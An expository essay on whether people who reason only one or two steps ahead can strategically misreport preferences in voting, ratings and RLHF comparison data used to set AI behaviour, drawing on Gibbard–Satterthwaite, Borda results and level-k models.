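# Can preference aggregation for AI behaviour be manipulated by participants who reason only a few steps ahead?

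## How preferences over AI behaviour are collected and how they can be misreported

Preference aggregation means combining many people's reports of what they want into one outcome. AI developers, and recently some public bodies, use it to decide how an AI system should behave. They ask paid workers, users or citizens questions, then count votes, average scores or train a model on the answers. Social choice theorists proved in the 1970s that almost every such procedure sometimes rewards participants for misreporting what they want. To recognise when misreporting would help, a participant usually has to guess what everyone else will report, and most people reason only a step or two ahead when they guess.

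Suppose a developer is deciding how its assistant should answer a question about abortion law. It asks three people to rate, from 0 to 10, a draft answer that sets out the arguments on both sides. Two think the draft deserves a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three answer honestly, the average is 5. But if the third person suspects what the others will enter and puts down 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 he thinks is right. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, use these numbers for an unspecified chatbot response. They point out that this tactic fails if the developer takes the median, which is 6 whether the third person enters 3 or 0.

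A report is sincere if it states a person's true preferences. Manipulation is submitting an insincere report to get an outcome that the person truly prefers. The term is not a moral judgment here, and it excludes fake accounts and paid votes, which count as attacks.

Both definitions assume that people have a preference to state. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) disputes this for many of the human judgements used to train AI systems. In its experiments on two collections of judgements about chatbot outputs, filtering out the most inconsistent participants flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. Careless and strategic answers can look alike in the data, which makes it harder to count manipulators in a real exercise.

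### Ballots, ratings and comparisons

Developers collect preferences over AI behaviour in three main ways. They can ask participants to vote on or rank written principles, such as "the assistant should not favour a political party", and compile the winners into a list that steers the model's training. They can ask for numerical ratings of particular answers, as in the example above, and combine these by a mean or a median. Or they can show a person two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use many thousands of these pairwise comparisons to fit a reward model, a scoring function that then guides the assistant's training.

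Training on comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it as the dominant technique for correcting what a language model has picked up from its raw training text. People called raters compare answers, and engineers fit a reward model to their choices. The engineers then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

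The standard version of this pipeline treats all raters as noisy observers of one shared standard of quality and pools their data, so nobody decides how to combine conflicting judgements. Conitzer and his co-authors, writing after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, objected that raters disagree on contested matters, so pooling their data amounts to an opaque form of voting. They want developers to borrow from social choice theory, a field that since the 1950s has studied the questions RLHF leaves open: whose judgement to ask for, in what format, and how to merge the answers. They expect this to make the system fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect better answers on matters of fact, since a diverse group is less likely to miss something. In one of their proposals, a small jury ranks the same set of answers, and developers merge the rankings by an openly stated rule before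 training the reward model on the collective ranking.

An explicit rule is easier to inspect and, at least for a participant who reads it, easier to game. Conitzer and colleagues list strategic feedback among the problems for their programme.

### What the rules do with the same ballots

An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns individual reports into one outcome. Conitzer and his co-authors use a set of 23 ballots that shows how much depends on this rule. Suppose the options are three policies for the abortion question: decline to answer (A), set out both sides (B), or give only the legal facts (C).

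| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Plurality gives one point to each voter's first choice, and B wins with 9 points to A's 8 and C's 6. Under t-approval, each voter's top t options each get one point, so plurality is the case t = 1. With t = 2, C wins with 19 points. The Borda count awards points by position, here 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. It elects C with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. The single transferable vote removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to their next choices, and it elects A.

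The median rule suits options that lie along a line, such as scores or degrees of caution. It orders participants by their favourite points and picks the middle participant's favourite. Nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. A rater whose favourite is below the median doesn't change the result by reporting an even lower point, and reporting a point above the median can only move the result further from what they want.

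### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that such rules are rare. As Conitzer and Walsh explain in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, the result applies to deterministic rules that always choose a single winner from three or more options, when voters may rank the options in any order. Every such rule has at least one of three defects: one fixed voter always gets their favourite, some option cannot win however people vote, or a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting. Few organisers would accept either of the first two defects, so most have to accept that their rule can be manipulated.

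A designer can get a strategyproof rule by dropping one of the conditions, but doing so has drawbacks. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. The median rule is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, but a designer cannot make them so, and discarding the ballots that break the pattern would force those voters to misreport. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over rules that each either count at most one voter's ballot or let at most two options win. Choosing one voter at random and following that voter's ballot is an example. Switching from rankings to grades does not help either, because another of Gibbard's theorems covers procedures of any format. It shows that if there are more than two possible outcomes and no dictator, somebody's best report will sometimes depend on what the others do.

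Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons for concern about strategic voting, though it may sometimes do no harm. If supporters of a hopeless candidate switch to a tolerable one, the result may well be the one that a better rule would have produced from sincere ballots. But a widely liked option can also lose because everyone expects it to lose, and the organisers will never learn how popular it was. People who know less about the other voters cast less effective votes. For a developer who wants to know what the public thinks about AI behaviour, the lost information may be the worst part, since the reports are often the whole purpose of the vote.

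The theorem proves that at least one possible set of ballots allows manipulation, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It applies equally to a rule that can be manipulated in one election out of a million and a rule that can be manipulated in half of all elections.

How easily a participant can find a successful misreport depends on the voting rule. Under plurality and Borda, a voter who knows all the other ballots can find one quickly by ranking the desired option first, then filling each lower place with any option that would not overtake it from there. Under the single transferable vote, the same problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows. Real participants seldom know the other ballots, which can weaken their incentive to manipulate. Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on this ignorance, comparing it to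 hoping that a computer stays secure because its workings are obscure.

The theorem also concerns one voter acting alone, while everyone else's ballot stays fixed. When several voters act, whether a misreport helps a voter depends on how many others also misreport, as the 23 ballots show. Under Borda, C beats B by one point when everyone is sincere. The nine voters who rank B, C, A can bury C, which means ranking it below A although they like it better. Each voter who does so takes a point from C and gives it to A. If two of the nine bury C, B wins with 24 points to C's 23 and A's 22. If five do and all the others stay sincere, A wins with 25, although all nine like A least. But if the four voters who rank A, B, C also misreport, by moving B to the top to stop C, then B wins even when all nine bury C.

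### How training on comparisons becomes a Borda election

Raters who compare pairs of answers do not fill in ballots, and the engineers who pool their choices do not announce a winner. The connection to voting lies in the statistical model that most of them fit, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that a rater prefers y to another answer z with probability

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

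If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to choose either. They should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and about 88% of the time if it leads by two. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

If all raters shared one standard, the fit would recover it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters have different standards, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count. Here, an answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This is the classical points total on a different scale. For example, if each of the 23 voters compared every pair of options, C would win 25 of its 46 comparisons, B 24 and A 20, the same numbers as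 their Borda points.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the model's scores rank answers by their actual win rates, which is the Borda order. At the best fit, the average win rate the model predicts for each answer equals its average win rate in the data; otherwise, moving that answer's score slightly up or down would improve the fit. Against the same rivals, a higher score always brings a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the actual win rates put the answers in the same order. The equality between predicted and actual win rates appears in a 1920s paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

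The result holds in an idealised limit with two main conditions. First, there must be unlimited comparisons, so that the data show exactly what share of raters prefers one answer to the other for every pair of answers. Second, the reward function must be unrestricted, so that each answer can get its best-fitting score without changing the scores of other answers. Siththaranjan et al. also assume in their proof that raters see pairs drawn uniformly at random.

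Within those limits, decades of theory and experiments on Borda elections are also evidence about AI training, and burying works the same way in both. A rater who prefers B, then C, then A can mark A as better than C to lower the score of C, B's closest rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have an incentive to misreport. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, add that developers end up using the Borda rule even when they intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

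The motive to misreport may be strongest for people in a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan et al. imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from its customers' comparisons of answers. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This spares the majority a small annoyance but greatly harms the minority. A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, so a poorer student who answers honestly cannot show how important the information is.

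The analogy is weaker for deployed systems. Many developers train only on the majority's choice for each pair of answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fitted model then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Under this rule, the 23 ballots would produce a three-way tie, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Real reward models also break the condition of unrestricted rewards, because a single network scores all answers and cannot change one score without shifting others. In the worst case, such a model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less, which the Borda count never does.

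*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) further weakens the inference that RLHF can be manipulated because it behaves like Borda. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answers. It also assumes that the finished model chooses between two answers with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry formula, whereas the Borda argument assumes that the model always takes the higher-scoring one. If raters answer without noise, and each rater's share of the labels is the same for every query, RLHF then has the same expected effect as drawing a rater at random and obeying that rater, which is strategyproof. Much of the incentive to bury therefore seems to come from the last stage of training, where the developer pushes the assistant towards the top-scoring answer. Actual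 training falls somewhere in between, because developers reward high scores but also penalise the assistant for drifting far from its starting point. Evidence from Borda elections therefore applies to RLHF only approximately.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

When each person's best choice depends on what everyone else chooses, the standard way to predict behaviour is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each person is making the best reply to the others. People often reach an equilibrium after long practice in a game, but a citizen in a one-off consultation has no such practice and would have to reach it by reasoning alone.

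Experimenters use a guessing game to show how people reason in practice. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who pick at random average 50. Someone who expects this should guess about 33, and someone who expects everyone else to guess 33 should guess about 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the equilibrium. Level-k reasoning models these steps. Level-0 participants follow some simple behaviour, called the anchor. Level-1 participants best respond to level 0, level-2 participants best respond to level 1, and so on. The cognitive hierarchy is a variant in which each participant responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. In this variant, a level-2 player who believes that half of the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average near 42 and guesses about 28.

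*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that people in laboratory games typically stop reasoning at level 1 or 2, even with plenty of time and writing materials. No published study seems to have measured the reasoning depth of raters or participants in consultations on AI behaviour, so applying this figure to them is an extrapolation.

Assumptions about level-0 behaviour need more care in voting than in guessing games. General-purpose models usually have level-0 players choose at random; *CHBench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, gives every available action the same probability. Random ballots are a poor model of an unreflective voter. *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (Elkind, Grandi and colleagues, 2018) instead assumes that level-0 voters are sincere, and cites the 2000 election in Florida. George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes,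 while 97,488 people, most of whom preferred Al Gore to Bush, voted for Ralph Nader. Evidently, many people vote for their true first choice regardless of the odds. For this reason, Elkind and her co-authors also prefer the cognitive hierarchy to plain level-k reasoning, in which a level-2 voter believes that everyone else is at level 1 and so ignores sincere voters.

At level 0, the three people who rated the draft on abortion law enter their honest ratings of 6, 6 and 3. At level 1, each expects the other two to be honest. The third rater enters 0, expecting to bring the average down from 5 to 4. The other two want an average of 6, so each enters 9. The average of 0, 9 and 9 is 6. Level 2 reasoning changes nothing, since these entries are already the best replies to each other. In this instance, one step of reasoning takes the group to the equilibrium, where the average equals the median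 of the honest ratings.

In an example from Elkind and colleagues, four people vote by 2-approval, and two of them have identical preferences. If everyone votes sincerely, these two get their second choice. Either of them could make their shared favourite win by approving their least-liked option instead of their second choice, but if both do this, their least-liked option wins. Two level-1 voters would both misreport and get that result. In the plain level-k model, two level-2 voters each expect the other to misreport, so both vote sincerely and their second choice wins. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 voter thinks the other may be at level 0 or level 1, so neither ballot is better in every case, and a cautious voter would stay sincere.

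A group of three or four people is easy to analyse on paper, but a consultation with a thousand participants is not, nor is a reward model fitted to the choices of many raters who never see one another's answers. For procedures of that size, we need evidence to determine whether shallow reasoning protects them from manipulation or only changes how they fail.

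## Theory of voting: what voters do when they think one or two steps ahead

Game theorists have modelled strategic voting since the 1960s, mostly assuming that voters can reason without limit. Elkind and colleagues believe they were the first to apply level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to elections. They argue that even an election with a modest number of voters is too complicated for anyone to reason through to an equilibrium.

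### The model

Everyone in the model knows the voting rule, the tie-breaking order and everyone else's true ranking. Level-0 voters vote sincerely. A level-1 voter assumes that everyone else votes sincerely, works out which options could win if they changed their own ballot, and casts a ballot that elects the one they most prefer. A level-1 voter who can't improve on the sincere result also votes sincerely.

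Under t-approval, one voter's misreport can elect only an option that ties with the sincere winner but loses the tie-break, or one that is a single point behind and would win the tie-break. The voter either adds a point to that option or takes one away from the winner. The model therefore applies to close votes. In a consultation with a thousand participants, a lone level-1 voter will usually have nothing to gain by misreporting.

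A level-2 voter believes that every other voter is at level 0 or level 1, without knowing which. Voters who could not gain by being the only one to misreport will vote sincerely at either level, so the level-2 voter can predict their ballots. The rest are potential manipulators, and their ballots are unpredictable. Some of them may vote sincerely, as the Nader supporters in Florida did, a possibility that plain level-k reasoning would rule out. With five potential manipulators who each have one beneficial misreport, the level-2 voter has to consider 2⁵ = 32 combinations of ballots. Elkind and her co-authors stop at level 2 because experiments suggest that very few people go further.

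Economists usually assume that a level-2 player assigns a probability to each level the other players might be at, often from a Poisson distribution, and a numerical payoff to each outcome, then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Voters' rankings don't include these numbers. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C may think B is almost as good as A or almost as bad as C, so their ranking doesn't show whether they would risk getting C for a chance of A. Elkind et al. also see no good reason to assume any particular distribution of levels among voters.

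They therefore rule out only votes that are a mistake whatever the odds. One vote weakly dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every case the voter considers possible, and better in at least one. A level-2 vote is any vote that no other vote weakly dominates.

This definition is permissive. In one of the paper's plurality examples, four people each have a different favourite among four options, and ties go to A, then B, C and D. The level-2 voter ranks the options A, B, C, D, and A wins if everyone votes sincerely. Each of the other three can elect their own second choice by switching to it. Depending on who switches, the level-2 voter's best choice may be to vote for A, B or C, so all three count as level-2 votes. If the others vote sincerely, voting for C elects C when the voter could have had A. But C is the best vote if the only person who switches is the one who can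 elect D.

For cautious voters, Elkind and colleagues use a stricter test. They call a vote improving if it weakly dominates the sincere vote, meaning that its result is never worse and is sometimes better across the cases the voter considers possible. A level-2 vote need not be improving, but if an improving vote exists, the sincere vote is not a level-2 vote.

Their 2-approval example shows the difference. Two voters rank the options B, C, A. The third ranks them A, C, B, and the fourth ranks them C, B, A. Ties go to A, then B, then C.

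| Ballots of the two B-supporters | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve B and C (sincere) | 1 | 3 | 4 | C |
| One approves B and A instead | 2 | 3 | 3 | B |
| Both approve B and A instead | 3 | 3 | 2 | A |

For a level-2 voter who supports B, moving the second approval from C to A changes the winner from C to B if the other B-supporter is sincere, but from B to A, the worst result for both, if the other also misreports. Neither ballot dominates the other, so both are level-2 votes, and the misreport is not improving. The model therefore does not predict what the two voters will do. A cautious pair would stay sincere and get C, while an optimistic pair would misreport and get A.

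A second step of reasoning can also lead people to misreport when they had no reason to at level 1. In another of their examples, six people vote by plurality. A, B and C get two votes each, and A wins on the tie-break. One of C's supporters ranks B second and can elect B by switching to it. The other ranks A second and B last, and cannot get a better result than A. This second supporter votes for C at level 1, but at level 2 they notice that B could win and vote for A. A then wins whether or not the first supporter switches, because the switch would only leave A and B tied at three votes each. Elkind and her co-authors call such a voter a counter-manipulator. The vote for A is improving, so it passes even the cautious test. An organiser who counts only the people who could gain by misreporting when everyone else votes sincerely therefore underestimates how many insincere reports may arrive.

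### Manipulators who get in each other's way

Simultaneous manipulation does not always end as badly as it does under 2-approval. *Gibbard–Satterthwaite Games for k-Approval Voting Rules* (Grandi, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) describes a plurality vote in which four people each vote for a different option and the tie-break elects the one that two of them like least. Each of these two ranks the other's favourite second and could elect it by switching to it, but if both switch, they swap votes and the disliked option wins again. The fourth voter, who ranks the winner second, can block these manipulations by voting for it, because no other option could then overtake it.

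Grandi and colleagues also ask whether these games have an equilibrium. Under plurality, at least one always exists. Under 2-approval, one exists if voters meet a mild rationality condition. Under 4-approval, there may be none, even if all voters change as little of their ballots as possible. When an equilibrium does exist, voters may still not know how to vote. The two B-supporters have two equilibria, in each of which one misreports and the other votes sincerely, but neither can know which of them should misreport.

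How much manipulators interfere with one another depends on the voting rule. When two voters could each gain by misreporting alone, each may gain, lose or be indifferent from misreporting if the other does too. This gives six possible combinations, ignoring which voter is which. *Games Gibbard–Satterthwaite Manipulators Play*, by Elkind, Grandi and colleagues, shows that Borda can produce all six but plurality only four. Under plurality, the two changed votes either cancel out or elect an option that one of the voters would have elected alone, in which case the other's change makes no difference. Under Borda, both voters may still gain by misreporting when the other does, or one may gain and the other lose. Borda voters who try to anticipate each other therefore have more possibilities to consider.

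Voters with identical preferences can undermine one another when they misreport without coordinating, because too few manipulators may fall short of the result they want and too many may overshoot it. Arkadii Slinko and Shaun White studied this problem in a group of voters who share a ranking and all consider the same misreport. They call the misreport safe if no combination of members using it gives the group a worse result than sincere voting, and at least one combination gives a better result.

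*Strategic manipulation in voting under higher-order reasoning* (Smaal, 2019) illustrates overshooting with four friends who choose a holiday by Borda count. Alice and Bob both rank Austria first, the Bahamas second and China third. Carol prefers the Bahamas, then China, then Austria, and Dave prefers China, then the Bahamas, then Austria. Sincere ballots give the Bahamas 5 points, Austria 4 and China 3. If Alice buries the Bahamas below China, all three tie at 4 and Austria wins the tie-break. If Bob also does this, China wins with 5 points, although he and Alice both rank it last. Alice should therefore bury the Bahamas if Bob won't, and vote sincerely if he will. But Bob faces the same choice, so they can go on guessing about each other's guesses forever. If Bob announces that he will vote sincerely and Alice believes him, she no longer has to guess and can bury the Bahamas.

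The same danger faces the nine voters in the 23-ballot Borda example who want to bury C, because B wins if two of them do it and A wins if five do. But Slinko and White proved that, with three or more options, every rule that lets any option win and has no dictator allows a safe manipulation for some set of ballots. Their result strengthens the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem but, like that theorem, does not show how often the opportunity arises.

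### A Borda election at different depths of reasoning

Slinko and White's definition of safety covers only people who share a ranking. An invented example shows what can happen when groups with different rankings reason about each other. Suppose a developer asks five jurors to rank three draft answers and combines their rankings by Borda count. Two jurors rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, A, B. Ties go to B, then A, then C.

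| Who misreports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 6 | 2 | A |
| One B-supporter buries A | 6 | 6 | 3 | B, on the tie-break |
| Both B-supporters bury A | 5 | 6 | 4 | B |
| One B-supporter buries A, one A-supporter buries B | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Both B-supporters bury A, one A-supporter buries B | 5 | 5 | 5 | B, on the tie-break |
| Both B-supporters bury A, both A-supporters bury B | 5 | 4 | 6 | C |

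At level 0, A wins. At level 1, each B-supporter sees that they can elect B by submitting B, C, A. The misreport is safe, since B wins whether one or both of them rank A last. The A-supporters are content with the sincere result and the C-supporter cannot improve on it, so these three stay sincere and B wins.

A level-2 A-supporter thinks that neither, one or both of the B-supporters might bury A. If neither does, A wins whether or not the A-supporter buries B by submitting A, C, B. If one does, burying B changes the winner to A. If both do, B wins either way. Burying B is therefore an improving vote, and even a very cautious juror would choose it. But both A-supporters reason this way, and if both bury B while both B-supporters bury A, C wins by 6 points to A's 5 and B's 4, although four of the five jurors sincerely rank C last.

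Each A-supporter wrongly expects the other to vote sincerely, because the other had nothing to gain at level 1 from doing otherwise. An improving vote cannot hurt the voter in any case they consider, but level-2 voters never consider that others might also be at level 2.

If the C-supporter also reaches level 2, this juror fears that B will win and moves A to the top, submitting A, C, B. With all five jurors at level 2, A wins with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4. The winner is therefore A at level 0, B at level 1 and A again at level 2, while C wins if only the A-supporters reach level 2. In this election, an organiser who knew that people reason one or two steps ahead could not tell from that alone whether the sincere winner would still win.

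### How hard the reasoning is

Theorists have long hoped that computational difficulty might discourage manipulation. Under t-approval, finding a level-1 vote is easy for every t. Finding a level-2 vote may be much harder, because the obvious method checks every combination of the other voters' possible ballots. The number of combinations doubles with each additional manipulator who has one misreport to consider.

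For plurality, Elkind and colleagues found a method that avoids listing the combinations. They treat each voter as sending one unit of flow through a network to an option the voter might support. A standard algorithm then determines whether the units can add up to a given pattern of scores. The method finds level-2 votes and improving votes in time that grows only moderately with the size of the election.

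Elkind and her co-authors extend this method to 2-approval by assuming that the level-2 voter expects level-1 voters to change no more of their ballots than necessary. They don't know whether a fast method exists without this assumption. Even with it, the method fails for 3-approval, because some manipulators can succeed only by withdrawing two approvals at once, and the network cannot represent such an all-or-nothing choice. They conjecture that 3-approval is hard but have not proved it.

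For t of 4 or more, they prove that deciding whether a vote is a level-2 vote is NP-hard, and that deciding whether it is improving is coNP-hard, which is an equally serious obstacle in practice. They prove this by building an election in which each manipulator's misreport adds a point to three particular options. A certain insincere vote can then backfire only if some group of manipulators raises every option on a list by exactly one point. To know whether the vote is improving, the voter must find out whether such a group exists, which is a well-known hard problem called exact cover.

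The published version, *Cognitive hierarchy and voting manipulation in k-approval voting* (Elkind, Grandi and colleagues, 2020), again reports fast methods for t = 1 and t = 2 and hardness from t = 4. The 3-approval and Borda cases both appear to be still open. Borda matters most for reward models, and Elkind, Grandi and colleagues name it as the most important rule left to study.

| Rule | Finding a level-2 vote |
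|---|---|
| Plurality (t = 1) | Fast |
| 2-approval | Fast if level-1 voters make minimal changes; otherwise unknown |
| 3-approval | Unknown; conjectured hard |
| t-approval, t ≥ 4 | NP-hard |
| Borda | Unknown |

Elkind and colleagues take these results to support the claim that strategic voting is computationally hard when manipulators reason about each other's actions. This hardness gives a real consultation only weak protection, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and most cases may still be easy. The proof also relies on very large elections. Its formulas turn even an exact cover problem with three elements into an election with more than 300 options and 100 voters.

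Small elections are easy to check by brute force. Suppose that seven jurors rank five answers by Borda count, and that one of them wants to allow for each of the other six either voting sincerely or submitting one possible misreport. The others' ballots can combine in 64 ways and the juror could submit 120 different ballots, so there are 7,680 elections to count, which a computer can do in a moment. The juror's main difficulty would be learning the other six rankings.

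The hardness is also poorly suited to keeping voters sincere, because it mainly hinders those who want to check whether a misreport might backfire. Less careful voters can skip that check and use a level-1 vote, which is easy to find. Difficult level-2 reasoning may therefore lead to more level-1 manipulation, though no theorem establishes what people will do when the calculation is too hard for them.

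Slinko and White's problem is easier than the level-2 voter's. Other researchers have found fast methods for identifying safe misreports under Borda and under t-approval for every t. Slinko and White's voter only has to consider how many like-minded people will join the same misreport, whereas a level-2 voter has to consider manipulators with many different aims.

### Whether awareness of other manipulators deters manipulation

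The examples show that knowing about other manipulators can change a voter's decision, but not how often it does. In *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*, Veselova and Karabekyan used a computer to calculate how often at least one voter has a reason to misreport. They covered 12 voting rules, with three options and between 3 and 20 voters, and treated every possible set of rankings as equally likely.

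They compared voters who differ in what they expect of the other potential manipulators. Naive voters, like those at level 1, expect all the others to be sincere. More wary voters check whether their misreport could leave them worse off than a sincere ballot if all the others misreport too. The wariest, who most resemble the level-2 voters of Elkind and colleagues, check this for every possible subset of the others misreporting. Voters drop the misreport if they find that it could leave them worse off.

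When voters know everyone's rankings, naive voters have a reason to misreport in at most 40% of cases under any of the rules. Under Borda, this share falls by at most 4 percentage points when voters allow for the possibility that all the others misreport, and the drop rounds to zero with 16 or more voters. Veselova and Karabekyan conclude that the threat from others' misreporting is too rare to be a serious obstacle to manipulation.

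The paper reports a larger effect for the wariest voters. With 20 voters, checking every subset lowers the share of cases in which voters would misreport under Borda by about 8 points, which is at least a fifth of the share for naive voters. Under the veto rule, the drop is about 17 points. With three options, veto is the same as 2-approval, the rule under which the two B-supporters elected their worst option.

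Veselova and Karabekyan count a voter who expects others to misreport as a manipulator only if that voter would also have misreported when naive, so their method can show awareness reducing the share of manipulators but never raising it. The count leaves out counter-manipulators, who misreport only because they expect others to. A full account of level-2 voting would include them, and the net effect of awareness would then be smaller than the reported drop, or might even be an increase.

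Awareness matters much more when voters know less. Veselova and Karabekyan assume that voters learn only the result of an opinion poll in which everyone was sincere. A voter misreports if doing so might help and cannot hurt in any situation that fits the poll. Naive voters usually misreport more often when they have less information. For example, someone who knows only that their last choice won a plurality poll can safely switch from their first choice to their second, because the result cannot get worse. When the poll reveals only the winner, naive voters have a reason to misreport in almost all cases with more than six voters, under every rule except veto and Copeland's.

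Wary voters respond very differently. The table gives the share of cases in which they have a reason to misreport in an election with 20 voters. For these rules, the figures are the same whether voters expect all or only some of the other manipulators to misreport.

| What the poll reveals | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full ranking of the options | 42% | 13% | 0% |
| All options tied for first place | 38% | 29% | 0% |
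| Only the winner after the tie-break | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Veselova and Karabekyan prove that the result in the bottom row also holds for large electorates under scoring rules, the family that includes plurality, Borda and t-approval. For any number of options, once the electorate exceeds a certain size, a voter who knows only the winner and expects all the other potential manipulators to misreport has no reason to misreport. With three options, this holds from five voters under Borda and from seven under plurality.

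For example, under plurality, suppose that a voter's last choice won the poll and the voter considers switching from their first choice to their second. Other people who dislike the winner may be switching to this voter's first choice, which might then need just one more vote to win. The voter could therefore prevent their first choice from winning by switching, and they cannot rule this out because they know only who won the poll.

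Borda loses this protection if the poll also reveals which options tied for first place, and its figure rises from 0% to 29%. A figure of 0% means only that every misreport carries some risk. A person who would accept a small chance of a worse result for a large chance of a better one might still misreport in any of these elections.

Raters who compare an AI system's answers usually see no poll. Veselova and Karabekyan cite earlier proofs that, under Borda, a voter who knows nothing about the other voters has no risk-free way to misreport. Applying this result to raters is an extrapolation from elections. Most raters will have some idea of what other people think about a contested subject, and they are free to take risks.

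Smaal's conclusion about deeper reasoning is less reassuring. She uses the plain level-k model, in which each voter believes that all the others reason exactly one step less. A rule that is immune to manipulation at level 1 is immune at every level, but a rule that voters can manipulate at level 1 is never immune at two levels in a row. If nobody misreports at one level, voters at the next level expect sincere ballots, so they have the same reasons to misreport as level-1 voters.

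Plurality behaves this way when voters know only the winner. Smaal proves that it is open to manipulation at level 1 and immune at level 2, and it must be open again at level 3 by her general result. However, Veselova and Karabekyan, whose counts use a similar definition, find exceptions to the level-2 immunity with four and six voters. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021), in *Strategic manipulation in judgment aggregation under higher-level reasoning*, study a related setting in which groups combine judgements on logically connected questions. They also find that some rules are immune at every level and others are manipulable at every level, with a third category in between.

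Manipulation returns at level 3 in the plain model because a level-3 voter is certain that everybody else is at level 2 and therefore sincere. Elkind and her co-authors reject this assumption. In a cognitive hierarchy, that voter would also have to allow for level-1 voters who misreport, and so would still face the risk that deters level-2 voters. Few people seem to reason beyond level 2, so the immunity at that level may matter more in practice than its loss at level 3. Smaal warns that her theorems don't imply that real people can always manipulate, and recommends studying particular rules at levels 2 and 3.

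In one of her examples, deeper reasoning creates a motive to misreport that did not exist at level 1. Two people vote by Borda on four options, with ties broken in the order A, B, C, D. The first voter's true ranking is A, B, C, D. She knows that the second voter's is either D, C, B, A or C, D, B, A, but not which. If the second voter's top choice is C, C wins the sincere vote, and the first voter could elect A instead by ranking C last. If it is D, A already wins, and the same misreport would elect D, her worst option, so at level 1 she votes sincerely to avoid that risk.

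At level 2 she works out what the second voter will do. He is also unsure of her ranking, but whichever rankings he thinks possible, he does at least as well by putting C first if he supports D. If he supports C, he has no reason to misreport. She expects the ballot C, D, B, A whether he supports C or D, so she ranks C last and gets A. She had voted honestly because she was uncertain about his ballot, and his manipulation removes that uncertainty by making his ballot predictable.

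Some procedures, such as online scheduling polls, let people revise their votes after seeing the current result. A voter who looks ahead may then worry that a successful misreport will provoke someone else to change their vote. In Smaal's example, six colleagues choose a meeting day by 2-approval, and Tuesday is winning. One of them prefers Monday and gets it by withdrawing her approval from Tuesday. A colleague who likes Monday least responds by moving one of his approvals to Wednesday. Wednesday, the first colleague's last choice, then wins, and nobody can get a result they prefer by changing only their own vote. Had she looked one step ahead, she would have left her vote alone and kept Tuesday. Smaal asked whether such foresight could make any familiar rule strategyproof. She proved that it does not for scoring rules, including Borda and t-approval, because there are always some sets of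 ballots for which a voter who looks one step ahead still gains by misreporting.

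## Theory of design: guarantees for participants who reason only a little

Few usable rules are strategyproof, so economists have looked for weaker guarantees that might be enough for people who know little or think only a step or two ahead. A designer can ensure that no profitable misreport is easy to spot, spare participants the need to guess what others believe, or build a procedure that works for people at every low level of reasoning.

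### Rules without obvious manipulations

The economists Troyan and Morrill introduced obvious manipulations in 2020, in work on matching problems such as school choice. They imagine a participant who understands the rule but knows nothing about the other reports. She can work out which outcomes are possible for each report she could submit, but not which are likely. A misreport is an obvious manipulation if its best possible outcome is better for her than the sincere report's best, or if its worst possible outcome is better for her than the sincere report's worst.

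Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, were the first to apply this test to voting. Most of the common rules they examined pass it, usually because no single voter can rule out any option. If a rule always elects an option that all voters but one rank first, then every option stays possible whatever the remaining voter reports, so no misreport can change her best or worst case. With three or more voters, this covers the single transferable vote, plurality with or without a runoff, and every Condorcet rule, which is a rule that elects any option that beats each of the others in a majority contest. Copeland's rule, which reward models follow when developers train on majority choices, is a Condorcet rule.

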